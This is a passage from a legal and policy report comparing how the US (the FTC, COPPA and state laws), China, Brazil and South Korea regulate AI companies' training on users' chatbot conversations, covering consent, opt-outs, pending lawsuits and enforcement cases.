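The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap. It can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

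Neither power fits ordinary training on chats very well. A company that announces the practice and then does what it announced hasn't deceived anyone. A working setting for turning off training also makes it harder to argue that users couldn't avoid the harm, although the argument is stronger if the setting is hard to find or doesn't do what its label suggests.

### Changing the terms after collecting the data

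The FTC has a stronger case when a company collects conversations under one promise and later changes it. *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post by FTC staff, warned that AI developers have a strong incentive to do this because their own users are the most readily available source of new data. The staff wrote that a company may break the law if it starts training on consumers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

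They based this on older cases. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, with changing its privacy policy so it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of outside firms it could share already collected data with.

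Such a case against Anthropic's August 2025 change would be weak, because the company announced the change publicly and left out old chats unless users resumed them. The FTC's staff did not discuss designs that favour one answer, such as a training switch that is on by default.

The warning was also a staff post, not a binding rule, and the agency has since changed its approach to AI. According to Gizmodo, it deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most from former chair Lina Khan's tenure. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency later removed other posts about AI, including one on the risk of harm to consumers. The deletions don't change the statute or undo the earlier cases, but they suggest that companies face less risk of a new case.

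### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete what they built with wrongly obtained data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the app automatically turned on face recognition for users outside three American states and the European Union, and they couldn't turn it off. The FTC also said Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos.

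Such an order avoids the problem that deleting a stored conversation doesn't remove its influence from a trained model. It also removes much of the incentive to train first and settle later. But Everalbum agreed to its order, so no court had to decide whether losing the models was a proportionate penalty. A judge might hesitate to order the deletion of a chatbot model that has a billion users and was trained mostly on other data. The company could instead offer to retrain from a version that predates the disputed conversations.

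The case over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is more relevant to chatbots because it concerned recordings of what people said. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and disregarding parents' requests to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The FTC said Amazon would also be banned from using children's information, voice recordings or location data to create or improve any data product after customers had told it to delete them. These terms restrict Amazon's future use of the data, whereas Everalbum had to destroy existing models.

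### Children's conversations

The Alexa case relied partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the nearest thing in federal law to an opt-in for chats. COPPA requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and services whose operators actually know a user is under 13.

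The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. The revised rule requires separate parental consent before a service discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation, the agency said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. The maker of a homework app therefore needs a second permission from parents before it gives children's questions to a chatbot developer for training. A company that trains its own models doesn't need separate consent, but it still needs the parents' general consent and has to describe the use to them. The rule also bans companies from keeping children's information indefinitely.

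General chatbots mostly avoid these requirements by setting a minimum age of 13. A 12-year-old who claims to be 13 can get an account, and the company may be able to say that it didn't know the child's real age. The law doesn't cover teenagers aged 13 to 17.

In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC mainly asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, but also how they use or share personal information from conversations and how they make money from engagement. The answers could show whether the companies train models on intimate conversations. The FTC used a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry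 cannot itself end in a fine.

### California and other states

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights to see, correct and delete personal information that larger companies hold about them, and to stop those companies from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. A company that trains its own chatbot on Dana's letter does neither, so the best-known opt-out in American privacy law doesn't apply. The act also requires a company to use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another compatible purpose. It is debatable whether training a future model is compatible with answering a question about mould.

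California's privacy agency considered letting people opt out of some uses of their data for training. It included this in an earlier draft of its regulations on automated decisions but dropped it before adopting the rules in 2025. A 2024 amendment to the state's privacy law may matter more, because it confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can produce it in an answer. A Californian whose address a chatbot repeats could therefore argue that the right to deletion covers the model as well as the stored chat, although the law doesn't specify how a developer should carry out such a request.

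Since 1 January 2026, another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must disclose where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, when they were collected, and whether they include personal information.

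This gives users some information about the practice but no control over it. A developer could comply by stating generally that its datasets include conversations from people who allowed training. Dana couldn't learn from that statement whether her letter was included, how many others had refused, or which stage of training used the data. Since July 2026, Connecticut has had a narrower disclosure rule, which requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

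Several states, including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, require consent to process sensitive data, which includes health conditions or diagnoses. On a plain reading, a company would need consent before training on the mention of the son's asthma, much as it would under Article 9 of the GDPR. Maryland's law is stricter, because it lets a company process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. Training the next model would be hard to justify on that basis, even with consent.

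These laws depend on state attorneys general for enforcement, and no public case appears to have applied them to training on chats. No state appears to require opt-in consent for training on adults' non-sensitive conversations.

### Lawsuits that test consent

Private lawsuits may settle some of these questions before legislators do. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September 2026, two days after Cox revealed Project Lily, in which contractors read users' conversations. They say that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were and that they never consented to review by "strangers" at other companies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

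OpenAI can cite its help pages, but the users can reply that permission to improve a model doesn't obviously allow a contractor to read about their marriage. A judge would also have to certify the class before the two users could represent anyone else. No ruling appears to have been reported.

A second proposed class action could make the training setting irrelevant for minors. A mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI in federal court in Northern California on 13 October on behalf of her children, aged 12 and 16. Her main claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, is that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it.

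The mother's argument comes from contract law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains that under California's Family Code, minors can't delegate power to others or make contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession. Such contracts are void from the start. She argues that ChatGPT's terms are among them, and that a child's claim to have a parent's permission doesn't count as consent. If she is right, it doesn't matter whether a child left training on or typed a false age.

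Treating the terms as void for minors would also remove the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, which is often a company's first defence against a class action. But Facebook defeated a similar argument in 2015, when a federal appeals court declined to treat its terms as void for minors who objected to appearing in advertisements. Minors can usually cancel a contract, but this is a weaker right because the contract remains valid until they do.

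The lawsuit also asks for a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens each child supplied. Bot Mutiny quotes the reasoning that if a thief turns stolen grapes into wine, the victim should get the value of the wine. Suppose a child supplied 100,000 of the 20 trillion tokens used to train OpenAI's models, and the company is worth $1 trillion, as the lawsuit asserts. An equal share per token would give the child $5,000. This calculation ignores the chips, engineers and customers that account for much of the company's value, and it pays the same per token for a pasted homework sheet as for a useful correction.

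According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI the next day also accuse it, as a secondary claim, of using children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out who is a child. Montana's suit includes a claim under its state privacy law.

### When training turns a vendor into an eavesdropper

Courts have gone further in cases about AI tools that handle calls for other businesses. These cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Section 631 of the act forbids outsiders to listen in on a communication without the consent of everyone involved. A company that takes part in a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it, so the main dispute is whether a vendor is an outsider or a tool of the business that hired it.

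ConverseNow supplies restaurants with an AI system that takes phone orders. A Domino's customer sued the company after giving the system her order, personal details and payment information. According to Wilson Sonsini, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because the customer had plausibly alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own services. The judge cited the company's website, which advertised a "self-learning system" that processed millions of live conversations each month.

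In November 2025 another California court let a similar case proceed against Invoca, whose software records customer calls and analyses them with AI. Holland & Knight (2026) note that courts disagree on the test. Some ask whether the vendor uses the conversations for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it could. Under the first test, a vendor can protect itself by not training on the calls. Under the second, which the ConverseNow judge adopted, it may also need a contract or technical design that prevents it from doing so.

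Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Even so, they give AI companies another reason to leave business customers' data out of training by default. The rulings are less helpful to someone who uses ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI is the other party to that conversation. Lawyers can avoid this problem by identifying a different company as the outsider to the conversation. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that began *Couture v. OpenAI* in May, a user alleges that OpenAI passed information to Meta and Google through their code on its website. That case concerns disclosure to other companies, so even if the user wins, OpenAI might not have to change how it trains its models.

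### China

China's rules address the training setting more directly than American law does. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires consent unless another listed ground applies, and none of those grounds is equivalent to legitimate interests. Sensitive information, such as health data, needs separate consent, which a company can't bundle into its general terms. A company also can't deny service to people who refuse a use of their data that the service doesn't need.

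China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover chatbots offered to the public in the country. Developers need consent or another lawful ground to train on personal information. They may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turns these duties into instructions. A provider that trains on users' inputs should keep a record of their authorization, give them a convenient way to opt out, and tell them clearly how to do so. If the opt-out is in a menu, users should be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks. The document sets out what companies should check when they assess a service for official registration, but it is not a law.

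The four-click limit is unusually practical because a regulator can test it with a phone. It is less clear what counts as a record of authorization. If accepting the general terms is enough, users still have to opt out, and the only difference is that the provider keeps a record. These rules don't limit what data the Chinese state may demand from a provider, and for some users those demands are the greater privacy risk.

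In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a stricter rule for chatbots that imitate human personalities or offer emotional companionship. The draft would have barred providers from training on users' interactions or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless another law provided otherwise. Users would generally have had to opt in before providers could train on the conversations in which people reveal most about themselves. Providers would also have had less data for detecting unhealthy attachment, although they could still have monitored conversations without training on them. Chinese regulators often revise drafts substantially, so this clause may not match current law.

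### Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, intervened early, but its case concerned public posts rather than user conversations. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD objected that Meta had relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using material that could include sensitive data, explained the change poorly, made it too difficult to object and failed to protect children. Meta responded by withdrawing some generative AI features from Brazil.

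The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify people through its apps and by email, give them a simpler objection form, and leave out the data of users under 18 until the authority finished its review. People without Meta accounts could object too, which most chatbot settings don't allow.

Brazil therefore ended up with a better opt-out rather than an opt-in. This gives some indication of how the authority might treat chats, though it could reasonably demand more for private conversations than for public posts.

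### South Korea

South Korea has the most direct precedent on reusing private messages. In April 2021 its Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties totalling about 103 million won on Scatter Lab, the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda. The company had collected people's KakaoTalk messages through apps that analysed their relationships, then used the messages to develop the chatbot. Its privacy policy mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. The commission decided that users had not given valid consent, because they could not have expected "new service development" to include a chatbot.

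A company that relied only on a similar phrase, such as "improving our services", might have the same trouble. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot trained on its own chats, because its users are more likely to expect that use than people who submitted messages for relationship advice.

In March 2024 the commission reported on its review of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean company Naver. It recommended that the companies tell users clearly when people review what users type, and make it easy to delete. The recommendations came more than two years before the reports about contractors reading ChatGPT and Copilot conversations.

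The commission reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had used what people typed to develop its AI without giving them a way to refuse, and had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance affiliate, without users' consent. DeepSeek added an opt-out from training during the investigation, which the commission accepted. The commission also recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed. New downloads, suspended since February, resumed at the end of April.

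### Opt-in, opt-out or disclosure

The table compares the rules for training on adults' chats. The entries for Europe and Britain draw on the cases described earlier. Where a regulator has dealt only with public posts, the entry shows how it treated those posts, as the nearest precedent.

| Place | Ordinary chats | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Opt-out, if the company passes the three-part test | Explicit consent for health data, on a strict reading |
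| United Kingdom | Opt-out with clear notice | Similar limits on health data |
| United States, federal law | No general duty to offer a choice, but companies must keep their promises | Parental consent under age 13 |
| California | Disclosure, with a right to deletion | Limits on incompatible uses |
| Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut | Disclosure | Consent for sensitive data |
| China | Authorization and an easy way to switch training off | Separate consent for sensitive data |
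| Brazil | Opt-out accepted for public posts | Minors left out of Meta's training during the review |
| South Korea | Opt-out accepted for DeepSeek | Valid consent for unexpected reuse of private messages |

None of these places clearly requires a separate opt-in for every ordinary conversation. But several of their laws require consent to use health information, and a general training switch may not provide it. A company can't easily meet this requirement by asking once at sign-up, because neither it nor the user knows then which conversations will mention an illness. It would have to detect sensitive passages as they arrive and either remove them before training or ask the user for consent to train on that conversation.
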